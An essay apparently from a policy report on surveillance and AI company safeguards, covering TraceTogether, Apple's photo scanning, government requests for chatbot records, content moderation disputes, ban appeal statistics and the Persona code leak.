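When Wikipedia's parent organisation sued the NSA, the US Justice Department hired a statistician, Alan Salzberg, to criticise Penney's work. In *Declaration of Dr. Alan J. Salzberg* (2019), he pointed out that 35 of the 48 articles had reached their highest monthly views before May 2013. This objection is weaker than it sounds, because an article that peaked during a news event in 2012 could still lose readers in June 2013 for another reason.

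Salzberg's objection to the model is better. The model assumes a single break in June 2013, so it could attribute a decline that had begun earlier to the disclosures. The combined views had peaked in April. Salzberg also found no long-term decline in data that ran to 2018.

The long-term part of Penney's result has another weakness. The Signpost's *The chilling effect of surveillance on Wikipedia readers* (2017) noted that the study counted only desktop views, while readers were moving to phones. Penney compared the falling trend with a rising one for Wikipedia as a whole, but the rising trend covered all platforms. A gradual move to phones could explain some of the difference, though not a sudden drop in one month.

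Other research also points to a modest effect. Penney cites one study that found a 5% fall in Google searches for sensitive terms, and another in which changes in people's privacy behaviour "faded quickly". Tucker (2021) reviewed the research in *The impact of online surveillance on behavior* and concluded that the chilling effect was meaningful, but Tucker had co-written the Google study. The disclosures probably put some people off lawful reading, at least for a while, but the 25% figure is too high to use as a forecast.

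### Apple's plan to scan photos

In August 2021 Apple announced that iPhones would check photos for known images of child sexual abuse before uploading them to its iCloud storage service. The phone would turn each photo into a hash, a short code that stays the same after small edits, and compare it with the hashes of known abuse images. According to a description quoted in Snopes' *Did Apple Say It Would Scan iPhones for Child Sexual Abuse Imagery?*, cryptography would hide the result of each comparison. Apple could look at the matching photos only after an account passed a threshold, initially about 30 matches. Its staff would then check them and report the user to a national child protection centre.

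The cryptography limited how much Apple could see, but the list of hashes determined what Apple could search for. A government might demand that Apple add the hash of a banned political cartoon. Apple promised to refuse such demands and to use only hashes that child-safety organisations in at least two countries had supplied. *Bugs in our pockets* (Abelson, Anderson and colleagues, 2024), written by fourteen security experts including Blaze, sets out the dangers of scanning on people's own devices.

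Apple postponed the plan within a month, after what DW's *US* (2021) called an outcry over possible surveillance and hacking, and dropped it in December 2022. In 2023, an Apple executive adopted the critics' argument in a letter quoted by readers of TidBITS's *Apple Explains Pullback from CSAM Photo-Scanning* (2023). He wrote that scanning for one type of content "opens the door for bulk surveillance" and asked how users could be sure that nobody had reconfigured the tool to look for political activity.

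The scanner never ran, so this case doesn't show whether a government would have forced Apple to widen the search. After Apple dropped it, West Virginia sued the company in February 2026 for failing to detect child sexual abuse images. According to the West Virginia Attorney General's *West Virginia lawsuit against Apple for allowing child sexual abuse materials*, Apple made 267 reports in 2023, while Google made 1.47 million and Meta more than 30.6 million. Those companies run different services, and the number of reports depends on how hard a company looks. But Apple almost certainly missed many images that the scanner would have caught.

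Apple instead expanded a feature that warns children when they receive or try to send nude images. The warnings may interrupt grooming without creating a record on anyone, but they do nothing about an adult who stores abuse images.

### TraceTogether in Singapore

Singapore launched its Covid contact-tracing programme, TraceTogether, in March 2020. Phones with the app exchanged coded signals over Bluetooth and kept a record of nearby devices for 25 days. People without a suitable phone could later carry a small token instead. If a user caught the virus, health officials could use the record to find people the user had met. In June 2020 the minister in charge, Vivian Balakrishnan, said that officials would use the data only for contact tracing.

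On 4 January 2021 a home affairs minister, Desmond Tan, told Parliament that the police could obtain the data under Singapore's Criminal Procedure Code (Tan, 2021, *Oral Reply to Parliamentary Question on Whether TraceTogether Data Will Be Used*). The next day, Balakrishnan admitted that he "had not thought of" the code when he gave his assurance (Mothership, 2021). The code already covered the data when he made the promise, so the police needed no new powers. The opposition Workers' Party (2021) argued that the government could have avoided the furore by being clear from the start.

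In February, Parliament limited police use of the data to seven categories of serious crime, including terrorism, murder and rape. Officials would have to return to Parliament to add more, according to the South China Morning Post's *Coronavirus*. In his speech on the law, *COVID-19 (Temporary Measures) (Amendment) Bill*, Tan (2021) explained that only officers of at least inspector rank could request the data, and that the criminal investigation department had to approve each request. Using the data for a lesser offence became a crime. During the debate, some members of Parliament were already asking the government to add other offences, such as crimes against vulnerable people, but Tan refused.

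The police had asked for the data once, after a murder in May 2020. They learned nothing useful because the suspect had not installed the app.

The disclosure hurt public opinion but did not reduce use much. *Public Perception of the Use of Digital Contact-Tracing Tools* (2022), which surveyed 4,097 people at a Singapore hospital between July 2020 and February 2021, found that comments about the technology were most negative in January 2021, when the police story broke. But by the end of April, only 1,155 of 4.9 million people had asked to leave the programme, according to Balakrishnan's *TraceTogether Programme Data Deregistration* (2021). People needed the app or token to enter shops and restaurants, so staying in the programme was not a sign of trust.

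The law also required officials to delete the data once a minister decided the country no longer needed the system. Officials had deleted it by 1 February 2024, according to the digital ministry's notice, *Discontinuation of TraceTogether and SafeEntry* (MDDI, 2024). The police, however, kept the data from the murder case indefinitely, in case someone challenged the conviction. *Contact tracing data deleted in Singapore but audit will add transparency* (Chng, 2024) argued for an audit of the deletion, since the public otherwise had to take the government's word.

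Deleting the data also made the programme harder to evaluate. In May 2026 a member of Parliament asked how many infections TraceTogether had found that ordinary tracing would have missed. The Ministry of Health replied in *Assessing TraceTogether's Contribution to COVID-19 Contact Tracing* (2026) that it no longer had detailed data on the programme, which had cost about 180 million Singapore dollars. An AI company can avoid this problem by publishing totals and error rates before it deletes the underlying records.

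### Legal demands for chatbot records

Companies keep AI conversations to provide a service and detect misuse, but investigators can demand them for unrelated cases. OpenAI's *Government User Data Request Policy*, in force since January 2026, requires US authorities to have a warrant or its equivalent to obtain the content of conversations. A subpoena, which investigators can often issue without a judge, is enough for details such as a name or payment record. Authorities can also ask OpenAI to preserve data for 90 days, and then for another 90 days, while they seek legal permission to see it.

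The table gives the number of government requests received in each half-year. OpenAI's latest figures come from its *Trust & transparency* page, and its earlier figures come from its *Report on Government Requests for User Data* for late 2025 and the 2024 edition. The last column comes from Anthropic's *Government Requests Report*, the latest one the company listed in July 2026.

| Type of request | OpenAI, July–December 2024 | OpenAI, July–December 2025 | OpenAI, January–June 2026 | Anthropic, July–December 2025 |
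|---|---|---|---|---|
| Account details | 57 | 224 | 620 | 20 |
| Conversations and other content | 13 | 75 | 146 | 2 |
| Emergency | 1 | 10 | 28 | 0 |

OpenAI's total rose about elevenfold in a year and a half. The rise isn't evidence of abuse, since it could reflect growth in the number of users and investigators learning that the records exist. The numbers are also tiny for a service with hundreds of millions of users. In late 2025, OpenAI disclosed content from 84 accounts. It provided data in response to only one of the ten emergency requests.

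The figures leave out US national security demands, which companies may report only in broad ranges. OpenAI reported between 0 and 249 for the second half of 2025, so the public can't tell whether it received none or more than 200.

Private lawsuits can also expose users' conversations. In May 2025 a federal judge ordered OpenAI to keep ChatGPT conversations that it would otherwise have deleted, including those that users had deleted themselves, because The New York Times wanted evidence for its copyright case. OpenAI's duty to keep new conversations ended that September, but the court later ordered it to give the newspaper's side 20 million conversations with identifying details removed. The order to keep conversations didn't affect business customers whose contracts stopped OpenAI from storing their data, because OpenAI had none to keep.

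### What it takes for a protection to fail

A designer can compare protections by asking who would have to act, and how, for each one to fail. The table lists them roughly from easiest to hardest to defeat.

| Protection | What would make it fail | Where it held or failed |
|---|---|---|
| Promise in a policy | One official or company changes course, or overlooks a law | Failed for TraceTogether |
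| Contract | The company offers new terms, or a court overrides the old ones | Held for OpenAI's business customers in 2025, but Anthropic ended zero retention for its newest models |
| Outside audit | The auditor lacks access, or nobody acts on the findings | Reviewers found the improper FBI searches, but only afterwards |
| Expiry date | Lawmakers renew the power | Congress repeatedly renewed the phone-records power before letting it lapse in 2020 |
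| Statute limiting use | Lawmakers amend it, or officials secretly stretch it | No known breach of Singapore's 2021 law, but the PATRIOT Act's limits failed |
| Deletion | Someone keeps a copy, or a court orders the company to stop deleting | Held for TraceTogether except in one case, and failed for ChatGPT in 2025 |
| Encryption, or never collecting the data | Someone breaks the encryption, or the company changes the design | Held for Signal in 2016, but Apple withdrew a feature in Britain in 2025 |

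When the messaging service Signal received a US grand jury subpoena in 2016, it could hand over only the dates the user joined and last connected, because it had nothing else. But a government can also target the design itself, as Britain did with Apple. It demanded access to encrypted iCloud data, and in February 2025 Apple stopped offering its strongest encryption to new users there. Users could at least see that the feature was gone, whereas a company can break a promise about stored data without anyone noticing.

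The order is approximate, because a good statute can protect better than a deletion promise that nobody checks. The protections also cover one another's weaknesses. An audit can't stop misuse by itself, for instance, but it can reveal whether a company deleted what it said it would.

The best choice also depends on the safeguard. An anonymous proof of age leaves no name that could be misused, but a company that monitors for planned violence has to keep at least some of what users write. The company can let an outsider check its deletions, and it can support a law that limits what others may do with the conversations it keeps.

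### Exceptions for serious crimes

Investigators reply that strict limits can lead to deaths. Tan asked Parliament to imagine that terrorists had carried out one attack and were planning more, and that contact-tracing records might reveal their accomplices in time. TODAY's *TraceTogether data use* (2021) reported that Balakrishnan said it would be "unconscionable" to inhibit police work. Australia, by contrast, banned every use of its app's data except contact tracing, according to Fortune (2021).

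Tan's example was hypothetical, and Singapore's one real request produced nothing. That is weak evidence against police access, because an exception for rare emergencies might go unused for years and then matter a great deal. The 2023 figures on abuse reports also suggest that a company can protect criminals when it declines to look for abuse.

Police access can also lead to deaths if it drives people away from a health tool. A contact-tracing app records a meeting only if both people carry it. If 92% of people carry it, the app covers about 85% of meetings (0.92 × 0.92), but if the share falls to 82%, it covers only about 67%. Singapore avoided such a fall partly by making the programme hard to leave, which an AI company usually can't do.

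A narrow exception can address much of the investigators' concern. The law would list the crimes that justify access, and only the legislature could add to the list. Investigators would ask a judge for an order covering a specific account and period, and would explain why other evidence was not enough. The company would send only the data the order covered and record the disclosure for an auditor.

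In an emergency, the company could disclose the data before a judge approved it, but investigators would have to seek approval within, say, two days. If the judge refused, the investigators would have to delete the data. The company would tell the user about the disclosure once doing so would no longer endanger anyone or harm the investigation. A judge would have to approve any long delay, so that secrecy did not continue by default.

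Singapore's law and OpenAI's policy each offer partial protection against other uses. Singapore limits access to investigations of listed serious crimes, but according to Tan, senior police officers approve it rather than a judge. OpenAI requires a warrant for conversations and promises to notify users, though it may do so after the disclosure if a court has forbidden earlier notice. But it has no list of serious crimes, and such a list would not let a company refuse a valid warrant. Only lawmakers can stop investigators from using chatbot records in minor cases. Until they do, a company's surest way to limit such use is to keep less data.

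## Learning from the backlash against content moderation

Social media companies spent years restricting posts they thought could hurt people, such as false cures and lies about voting. Many Americans came to see this as political censorship, and in 2025 Facebook's parent company, Meta, abandoned part of its moderation system. AI companies now face the same accusation, sometimes from the same politicians.

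### How moderation came to look like censorship

In April 2022 the US Department of Homeland Security announced a Disinformation Governance Board without clearly explaining what it would do. Critics called it a "Ministry of Truth", after the propaganda office in George Orwell's *1984*. The department replied that the board would only coordinate existing work and would have no power over what Americans said, but paused it after three weeks. In June two Republican senators published internal documents that included notes for a planned meeting with Twitter about working together against disinformation. The documents made it reasonable to ask how far the board's influence would reach, though they did not show that it would have ordered anyone to remove posts. The department dissolved the board in August.

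Elon Musk bought Twitter that October and let selected journalists publish internal messages, known as the Twitter Files. The first batch showed employees arguing in 2020 about a New York Post story based on a laptop that had belonged to Hunter Biden, whose father was running for president. Twitter blocked the story under a rule against hacked material and reversed the decision within two days. Matt Taibbi, the journalist who published these messages, wrote that he had seen no evidence of government involvement in the decision. Later batches showed the FBI sending Twitter lists of accounts that might be breaking its rules, and Twitter limiting the reach of some accounts without telling their owners, as some people had suspected. But in 2023 Twitter's lawyers, now working under Musk, argued in court that the files did not show government coercion.

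Many Americans also distrusted the outside fact-checkers who rated posts for Facebook. *Community notes increase trust in fact-checking on social media* (Drolsbach, Solovev and Pröllochs, 2024) cites surveys in which half of US adults and 70% of Republicans considered fact-checkers biased. On 7 January 2025 Mark Zuckerberg, the head of Meta, Facebook's parent company, announced that Meta would stop using them in the United States, calling them "too politically biased". Users would instead write notes on misleading posts, as users of X (formerly Twitter) already did.

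Meta also estimated that one or two in every ten of its removals might be mistakes. Any such mistakes were Meta's own, since the fact-checkers only rated posts and Meta decided what to do about them. Donald Trump, who had warned that Zuckerberg could go to prison for interfering in the election, took office 13 days after the announcement. Meta may have been responding to lost public trust, fear of the new government, or both.

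### What the Supreme Court left open

Missouri, Louisiana and five social media users sued dozens of federal officials and agencies in 2022, claiming that the officials had pressured platforms to suppress posts about Covid and elections. The evidence included a message in which a White House official, frustrated that Facebook had not removed a post, wrote, "last time we did this dance, it ended in an insurrection". Other officials publicly raised the possibility of changing antitrust law and Section 230, which protects platforms from most lawsuits over what their users post. A federal appeals court found that several agencies had probably coerced the platforms or significantly encouraged their decisions, and ordered them to stop.

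In *Murthy v. Missouri* (2024), the U.S. Supreme Court overturned that order by six votes to three. It did not decide whether the officials had violated the First Amendment, or when persuasion becomes coercion, because the majority held that the plaintiffs lacked standing, the right to bring the case. To get an order against future pressure, they had to show a substantial risk that a particular official would soon cause a particular platform to restrict one of them. They failed to show this because Facebook had expanded its Covid rules before the White House contacted it, platforms had sometimes told officials that a post broke no rule, and the pressure had largely subsided by the time the plaintiffs sued.

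Justice Samuel Alito, dissenting, wrote that the White House's campaign had "all the hallmarks of coercion", as the National Constitution Center reported. Sperry (2024), in *What Does Murthy v Missouri Mean for Online Speech?*, warned that such pressure may now escape court review unless the platforms themselves sue. A company that wants government contracts or lenient regulation has good reason not to sue.

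In March 2026 the states settled with the Trump administration. The settlement bars the Surgeon General, the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention and the government's cybersecurity agency from threatening social media companies with punishment to make them suppress protected speech. Officials can still give companies information and publicly call a post false, according to the First Amendment Encyclopedia's *Missouri v. Biden, Consent Decree (2026)*. Particle News reported that the restrictions last ten years and cover only the plaintiffs' accounts.

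The Office of Senator Eric Schmitt's *Schmitt Celebrates Historic First Amendment Victory in Landmark Missouri V. Biden Case* (2026) announced that the settlement "concludes" that the government censored Americans. Schmitt had started the lawsuit as Missouri's attorney general. But a settlement is not a court's finding, and the plaintiffs negotiated this one with an administration that already agreed with them. Two lower courts had found that officials probably violated the First Amendment, but those findings were preliminary, and the Supreme Court overturned the resulting order without deciding the question.

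The best argument against the officials is that they had power over the companies and made many of their demands in private, and the people whose posts disappeared could not tell who was responsible. This argument holds even if there was no secret plot. The companies could also be wrong about the facts. In February 2021 Facebook began removing claims that Covid was man-made, which kept people from arguing about an open question. It stopped in May as the possibility of a laboratory accident received more serious attention.

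The platforms' defenders reply that private companies may choose what they publish, and that false claims about vaccines or polling dates can do real damage. Officials need to be able to warn platforms about such claims. Some of the evidence of censorship was also weaker than it sounded. A lower court found that Twitter had set up a "streamlined process for censorship requests" for the White House. The Supreme Court checked the record and found that an official had asked Twitter to remove an account impersonating President Biden's granddaughter, and that Twitter had pointed the official to a portal for reporting similar accounts.

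On this evidence, some officials put improper pressure on platforms that would have removed many of the same posts anyway. An AI user whose account was closed after a call from an official would find it just as hard to prove that the call was the reason. A company can prevent this by logging every government request to ban a user or restrict a kind of answer, and recording whether its own rules already required the action. It should publish the totals and, where the law allows, tell the user about the request.

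### How a neutral rule can punish one side more

Conservatives often pointed out that platforms suspended them more often than liberals. *Social media users' actions, rather than biased policies, could drive differences* (Mosleh, 2024) describes a study of 9,000 Twitter users who posted election hashtags in October 2020, half for Trump and half for Biden. By July 2021, Twitter had suspended 19.6% of the Trump group and 4.5% of the Biden group. But the Trump group had also shared four times as many links to low-quality news sites.

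Suspension totals can't settle the argument, as a hypothetical example shows. Two groups each have 10,000 members, and a platform bans people who repeatedly share hoaxes.

| | Members who break the rule | Share of them the platform catches | Bans |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equal enforcement, group A | 400 | 80% | 320 |
| Equal enforcement, group B | 100 | 80% | 80 |
| Biased enforcement, group A | 400 | 80% | 320 |
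| Biased enforcement, group B | 400 | 20% | 80 |

Group A gets four times as many bans under both kinds of enforcement. To tell the two kinds apart, someone has to find out how many members of each group broke the rule, including those the platform missed.

To check that "low-quality" didn't just mean "conservative" in the Twitter study, the researchers collected ratings of the news sites from a politically balanced panel of 970 people as well as from fact-checkers. Reason's *Can Differences in 'Misinformation' Sharing Explain Political Disparities in Social Media Suspensions?* reports that the pattern held even when they used only the Republicans' ratings. However, they didn't know why Twitter had suspended each account. In January 2021 Twitter removed more than 70,000 accounts linked to the QAnon conspiracy theory, which probably explains some of the gap. The study shows that unequal suspensions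 don't prove bias, but it leaves open whether Twitter was fair.

*Republicans are flagged more often than Democrats for sharing misinformation* (Renault, Mosleh and Rand, 2025) looked at individual posts instead of whole websites. On X, a user's note appears under a post only if people who usually disagree with one another rate it as helpful. Among 19,569 notes that met this standard, 2.3 times as many were on posts by Republicans as on posts by Democrats, although Democrats posted more overall. Biased raters are therefore unlikely to explain the difference. But according to *Community Moderation and the New Epistemology of Fact Checking on Social Media* (2025), notes on divisive political subjects rarely win agreement from both sides, so the sample leaves out many of the posts people argue about most. *Is Fact-Checking Politically Neutral?* (2023) says a full answer would probably need a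 representative sample of all the misinformation in circulation, which nobody has.

The imbalance could also reverse. Reason suggests that Democrats were more likely to share dubious explanations for losing the 2016 election. Similarly, an AI company that bans people for threatening officials may ban more supporters of whichever party has just lost power.

An AI company's bans will fall unevenly on political, national and religious groups even if the company never looks at who belongs to them. To check this the way the table suggests, the company would have to record its users' politics, which would create the kind of file critics fear. A better method is to write pairs of test conversations that differ only in the group involved, such as a threat against a Republican senator and the same threat against a Democratic one. If the software flags 90% of one set and 60% of the other, the company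 has found a bias without collecting anything about its users.

Paired tests can't detect a slant in the rule itself. A ban on "extremist ideas" could pass every paired test and still depend on what whoever wrote it considers extreme. A ban on helping someone build a bomb depends much less on political judgment.

### The dispute reaches AI

In December 2024, Republicans on the House Judiciary Committee published a report accusing the Biden administration of trying to control AI to suppress speech. In March 2025, the committee's chairman, Jim Jordan, asked 16 technology companies, including OpenAI and Anthropic, for their communications with that administration. The request extended the argument about social media to chatbots, but it was not evidence that officials had pressured AI companies in the same way.

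Critics had a good example of a company's values distorting a model's output. In February 2024, Google's Gemini produced pictures of Black and Asian people as Nazi-era German soldiers, because Google had tuned it to show a range of people without allowing for cases where that made no sense. Google apologised and paused the feature. The tuning was not meant to prevent serious harm, but people who saw the pictures could reasonably wonder what else Google had adjusted.

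In July 2025 President Trump signed the order *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government*. It told agencies to buy only language models that are truthful and ideologically neutral, and it described "diversity, equity, and inclusion" as an ideology that interferes with those aims. Companies can meet the neutrality requirement partly by disclosing the instructions they give their models. The order lets officials decide what counts as neutral, and a company that wants federal contracts may change the model it sells to everyone, though supporters can say that a government may choose what it buys. Someone who objected to the Biden administration's pressure on Facebook has reason to object to the order too.

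In June 2025 Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick also renamed the government's testing body, the US AI Safety Institute, as the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. He said that "censorship and regulations have been used under the guise of national security". Yet the centre kept the job of testing models for risks involving cyberattacks and biological and chemical weapons. A year later, Lutnick's department barred foreigners from Anthropic's newest models on security grounds. The administration evidently objected much more to some of what it associated with the word "safety" than to restricting dangerous capabilities.

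The claim that AI safety is censorship is partly right when "safety" is used broadly. Companies have used the word for rules on offensive language, political bias and misinformation as well as weapons. Refusing to argue against immigration limits the opinions people can get a model to express, while refusing to help make nerve gas doesn't stop anyone from expressing an opinion. If a company puts both kinds of refusal under one policy and reports them in one figure, people who dislike the rules on opinion have reason to distrust the rules on weapons.

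A company can separate misuse safeguards from content moderation by giving the safeguards their own rules, filters and published statistics. It should also name the specific danger, such as "help with biological weapons", instead of citing "unsafe content". Some cases will remain difficult, such as a foreign government using a chatbot to run hundreds of fake American accounts. In that case, the company can target the deception, whichever party the accounts support.

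### Whether explanations change behaviour

Research on police suggests that people defer more readily to an authority whose procedures seem fair. Several studies have tested whether this also applies to online rules, starting with whether giving people a reason helps.

*Did You Suspect the Post Would be Removed?* (Jhaver, Appling and colleagues) surveyed 907 Reddit users a few hours after moderators removed their posts. Only 18% accepted that the removal was appropriate, and 37% did not understand why it had happened. Users who had received an explanation were more likely to think the removal was fair.

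In *Does Transparency in Moderation Really Matter?*, Jhaver, Bruckman and Gilbert (2019) analysed 32 million Reddit posts and found that users who were told why a post was removed had lower odds of having another removed. Explanations written by people had no significant advantage over those sent by software. But the researchers did not randomly assign explanations, so moderators may have given them more often to users who were likely to improve anyway.

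More recent data suggest that automated notices may even have advantages. In *Who, Why, and How*, Zhou, Young and colleagues (2026) examined 11.8 million removals on Reddit between 2021 and 2025. Users were more likely to keep posting within the rules after a notice from a bot than after one from a named moderator or a shared "modteam" account. Notices from shared accounts were associated with the largest drop in posting. This is weak evidence that bots cause better behaviour, because bots may handle easier cases and the researchers identified bots by looking for words such as "bot" in usernames. But it does suggest that a company does not need a person to write every notice. They also found that longer explanations could backfire after serious violations, though they were associated with less resistance in routine cases.

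People can also learn from explanations given to others. *Bystanders of Online Moderation* (2023) found that Reddit users who saw someone else receive an explanation became more active than similar users who didn't. AI bans are private, so other users don't see the reason. A company could get some of the same benefit by publishing anonymised examples of conversations that led to a ban and similar ones that didn't.

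### When the process matters less than the outcome

*Procedural Justice and Self Governance on Twitter* (Katsaros, Tyler and colleagues, 2022) surveyed 10,487 people who had recently broken Twitter's rules and tracked their violations for the next 90 days. Those who felt fairly treated broke fewer rules afterwards, even after the researchers accounted for past violations, but the link was weak (beta = −0.05, where −1 usually means a perfect negative relationship). Only 1.6% of respondents said they had wanted to harm someone, while nearly a third had considered their post appropriate and 10% didn't know that Twitter had rules.

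Cooperative people might be more likely both to feel fairly treated and to follow the rules, so feeling fairly treated may not itself cause good behaviour. An earlier experiment on Facebook, which Katsaros and colleagues cite, addressed this problem by randomly choosing some people whose posts had been removed to receive a message emphasising the fairness of Facebook's procedures. They were less likely to break the rules again than people who received no message.

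In the Twitter survey, people's overall sense of fairness depended more on the process, such as whether Twitter explained itself and treated them with respect, than on whether they agreed with the decision. *Comparing the Perceived Legitimacy of Content Moderation Processes* (Pan, Yakhmi and colleagues, 2022) found the opposite. In that study, 93 US Facebook users each saw four decisions about disputed posts. The study randomly varied whether Facebook had supposedly removed the post or left it up, and whether the decision had supposedly been made by a paid contractor, an algorithm, an expert panel or a jury of users.

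Participants rated each decision-maker's legitimacy on a scale with a 20-point range. Expert panels scored 1.8 points higher than algorithms and 1.7 higher than juries, while contractors did not differ significantly from any of the others. The gap between participants who fully disagreed with a decision and those who fully agreed was about 7.4 points, about four times the largest gap between decision-makers.

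The two results are easier to reconcile than they look. Pan and colleagues varied only a short description of who made the decision, and they chose posts that divided opinion, so the outcome could have a larger effect. The Twitter users were judging their own treatment by the company. They also rated the process and its overall fairness in the same survey, so someone angry about losing a post may have marked down both. Neither study suggests that a good process will win over someone who thinks the rule is wrong.

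Just over half of participants (51%) chose the algorithm as the most impartial of the four, but 34% chose it as the least trustworthy. Some would trust it only if people checked its decisions or heard appeals. Many also preferred groups to individuals, whom they suspected of following their own opinions.

Explanations can help even on divisive subjects, though only a little. Drolsbach and colleagues showed 1,810 Americans 36 social media posts, half of them misleading. Some participants saw the misleading posts with a bare warning from experts, others with a bare warning from users, and others with a note from users that explained the problem. Replacing the experts' warning with the explanatory note raised trust by 4.8 percentage points. Participants trusted a bare warning from users slightly less than one from experts, so the benefit probably came from the explanation, not from who wrote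 it. The experiment did not include experts' warnings with explanations, which would have settled this.

The notes helped least where resistance was strongest, with a gain of only 2.3 points among Trump-leaning people for posts that fitted their politics. The researchers chose notes that X users with different views had already found helpful, so an ordinary explanation from a company may help less.

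### Why 11% is not the error rate

Explanations and appeals matter more as a company bans more people. Anthropic banned 11.4 million accounts between January and June 2026, nearly eight times as many as in the previous six months. It received 398,000 appeals and reversed 42,000 bans, a success rate of about 11%, up from 3.3%.

The number of appeals equals only 3.5% of the number of bans, so it doesn't follow that 11% of all the bans were mistakes. Spammers have little reason to appeal, while a wrongly banned customer may be desperate to return, which would make the error rate among the other 11 million bans much lower. But some innocent people don't appeal because they missed the notice, can't write confidently in the language of the form, or expect nobody to read it.

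It would be just as wrong to divide the 42,000 reversals by all 11.4 million bans and report an error rate of 0.4%, because that assumes every unappealed ban was correct. The table shows how much the error rate depends on this assumption. In the table, every reversal counts as a mistake and every rejected appeal as a correct ban, with no adjustment for appeals that may concern earlier bans.

| Assumed share of mistakes among bans nobody appealed | Mistaken bans in total | Share of all bans |
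|---|---|---|
| None | 42,000 | 0.4% |
| 1% | About 152,000 | 1.3% |
| 5% | About 592,000 | 5.2% |
| 11% | About 1.25 million | 11% |

The rise in successful appeals is also hard to interpret. Anthropic may have made more mistakes, its reviewers may have become more lenient, or it may have banned a different mix of accounts. Its published totals don't separate spam cases from weapons cases, or decisions by software from decisions by people.

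An audit could replace these guesses. If independent reviewers examined 2,000 randomly chosen bans and found that 2% were wrong, the true rate would probably lie between about 1.4% and 2.6%. Most of those bans might be for spam, so the company should draw a separate sample for each reason it bans people. A 2% error rate among throwaway accounts matters much less than the same rate among people accused of planning violence.

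### A notice that people can use

Many notices give people nothing to respond to. A moderation expert quoted in *Content Moderation Futures* (2025) complained that TikTok tells people only that they violated its Community Guidelines, and that after they click a button to appeal, they don't know what happens. A better notice from an AI company might read:

> We closed your account on 3 March because you asked for software that steals passwords, which breaks our rule against malicious code. A program flagged the conversation on 2 March and an employee confirmed the decision. You can download your data until 3 June. If you think we made a mistake, you can appeal until 3 September by telling us what you were trying to do and attaching any evidence, such as a contract for security testing. An employee who played no part in the first decision will reply by email within 14 days.

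The ban notice identifies the conduct and the rule, so an honest user can explain the misunderstanding. It doesn't reveal which words or patterns triggered the program. If a government asked for the ban, the notice should say so unless the law forbids it.

A six-month window for appeals gives people time to find out about the ban and gather evidence. The European Union's Digital Services Act already requires online platforms to accept complaints for at least that long, and forbids them to decide complaints by automated means alone. A fourteen-day deadline for decisions balances careful review against the needs of someone who depends on the account for work. If the company misses the deadline, it should restore the account's ordinary functions until it decides, except where the ban concerned serious violence or the sexual abuse of children.

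Software can send the notice, since the Reddit studies found no advantage in having a person do it. A person should decide the appeal, and should be able to reverse the ban and see enough of the conversation to judge it. The company shouldn't ask for a passport unless the appeal is about identity, because collecting such documents creates its own risk.

Human review at this scale is expensive but possible. If each of Anthropic's 398,000 appeals took ten minutes, reviewers would need about 66,000 hours, the work of roughly 83 people working 800 hours each over six months. Clearer notices would probably bring in more appeals. A company could save time by letting software grant appeals when the mistake is obvious, such as a ban caused by a faulty update, while leaving every rejection to a person.

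A company sometimes has to delay a notice, for instance when an email about a closed account could warn someone the police are about to arrest. The company should set a date for reviewing each delay. A spammer with hundreds of accounts can get a shorter notice, as long as it names the rule they broke and offers an appeal.

An appeal can correct a mistaken ban, but it can't settle whether the rule itself is good. For that, Pan and colleagues recommend a visible, independent panel of experts that drafts the guidelines and hears the most controversial appeals. An AI company's panel would need members who understand weapons and computer security as well as free speech, and who don't all share the same politics. The company should publish the panel's advice and explain any decision not to follow it.

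## Answering rumours and deciding whether to change course

Appeals and expert panels help people who complain through the proper channels. A public accusation spreads much faster, and it often mixes true claims with false ones, so a company can't simply admit or deny it.

### Sorting an accusation

A company can deal with an accusation in five steps.

1. Split it into separate claims, and write down what evidence would settle each one.
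2. Sort the claims into those that are true, those that are possible but unproven, and those that are false. If the only evidence against a claim is the company's word, the public has good reason to treat it as unproven.
3. Publish what outsiders can check, such as settings, contracts, dates or an auditor's findings, together with any explanation they need.
4. Fix whatever is true without waiting for the argument about the rest to end.
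5. Keep, narrow or withdraw the safeguard.

The decision to change course should depend on what the safeguard achieves as well as on how many people are angry. If the accusation is false and the safeguard works, the company should keep it and explain it better. If the safeguard collects more data or affects more people than its purpose requires, the company should narrow it. Withdrawal makes sense when the safeguard prevents little harm, or when a less intrusive measure would prevent nearly as much. But withdrawal can also harm people, as critics argued after Apple dropped its plan to scan photos for child abuse.

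### What researchers found in Persona's code

Persona, which checks identities for OpenAI and Anthropic, faced a mixed accusation in February 2026. L33tz reports in *Hackers Expose Age-Verification Software Powering Surveillance Web* that three security researchers went looking for a way around Discord's newly announced age checks and instead found 2,456 files of Persona's code on an open web server. The files were source maps, which turn the compressed code a browser downloads back into code that programmers can easily read.

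The researchers published their findings on 16 February. In their title, reproduced in OpenAI Developer Community's *OpenAI Non-Announcement* (2026), they accused OpenAI, the US government and Persona of building a machine that "files reports on you to the feds". The code included a tool for sending suspicious activity reports to FinCEN, the Treasury agency that receives them from banks, but the researchers had no record of anyone using it to report a ChatGPT user.

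One of the three, who goes by Celeste, then exchanged ten emails with Persona's chief executive, Rick Song. Celeste (2026) published the emails in full in *the watchers, pt. 2* and marked which of Song's statements outsiders could verify.

| Claim | What outsiders could check | Persona's answer | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| Persona left readable code online | The files themselves | It was an oversight | True |
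| Persona runs 269 checks on everyone | The code contains 269 checks | Customers choose which ones to run | Unsupported |
| Persona reports OpenAI's users to FinCEN | The code contains a filing tool | Only financial institutions use it, with their own credentials | Unproven, and so is the denial |
| OpenAI screens people against a watchlist | A server named "openai-watchlistdb" had run since November 2023 | It compares names, birth dates and countries with public sanctions and warning lists | True, but the details rest on Persona's word |
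| Persona compares ChatGPT users' faces with those of politicians | The code can compare faces | OpenAI doesn't use this function | Unproven |
| A server called "onyx" links Persona to the US immigration agency ICE, which bought software of that name | The code never mentions ICE or the software | An engineer named the server after a Pokémon | No evidence beyond the name |

The server's address also made the discovery look worse. It contained "gov", and Persona was seeking the security approval that cloud companies need to sell to US agencies. *Post-incident review* (Harris, 2026), Persona's own account, describes the server as a test system that held no customer data and had never had a federal customer. Song said Persona had no federal contracts but was pursuing some to check the identities of agencies' own employees.

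### Why a function is not proof of its use

Persona sells software to banks, employers and social networks, and its code includes functions for all of them. Song told Fortune that the 269 checks were options and that a customer wouldn't necessarily need them all (Gioino, 2026, *Discord distances itself from Peter Thiel–backed verification software*).

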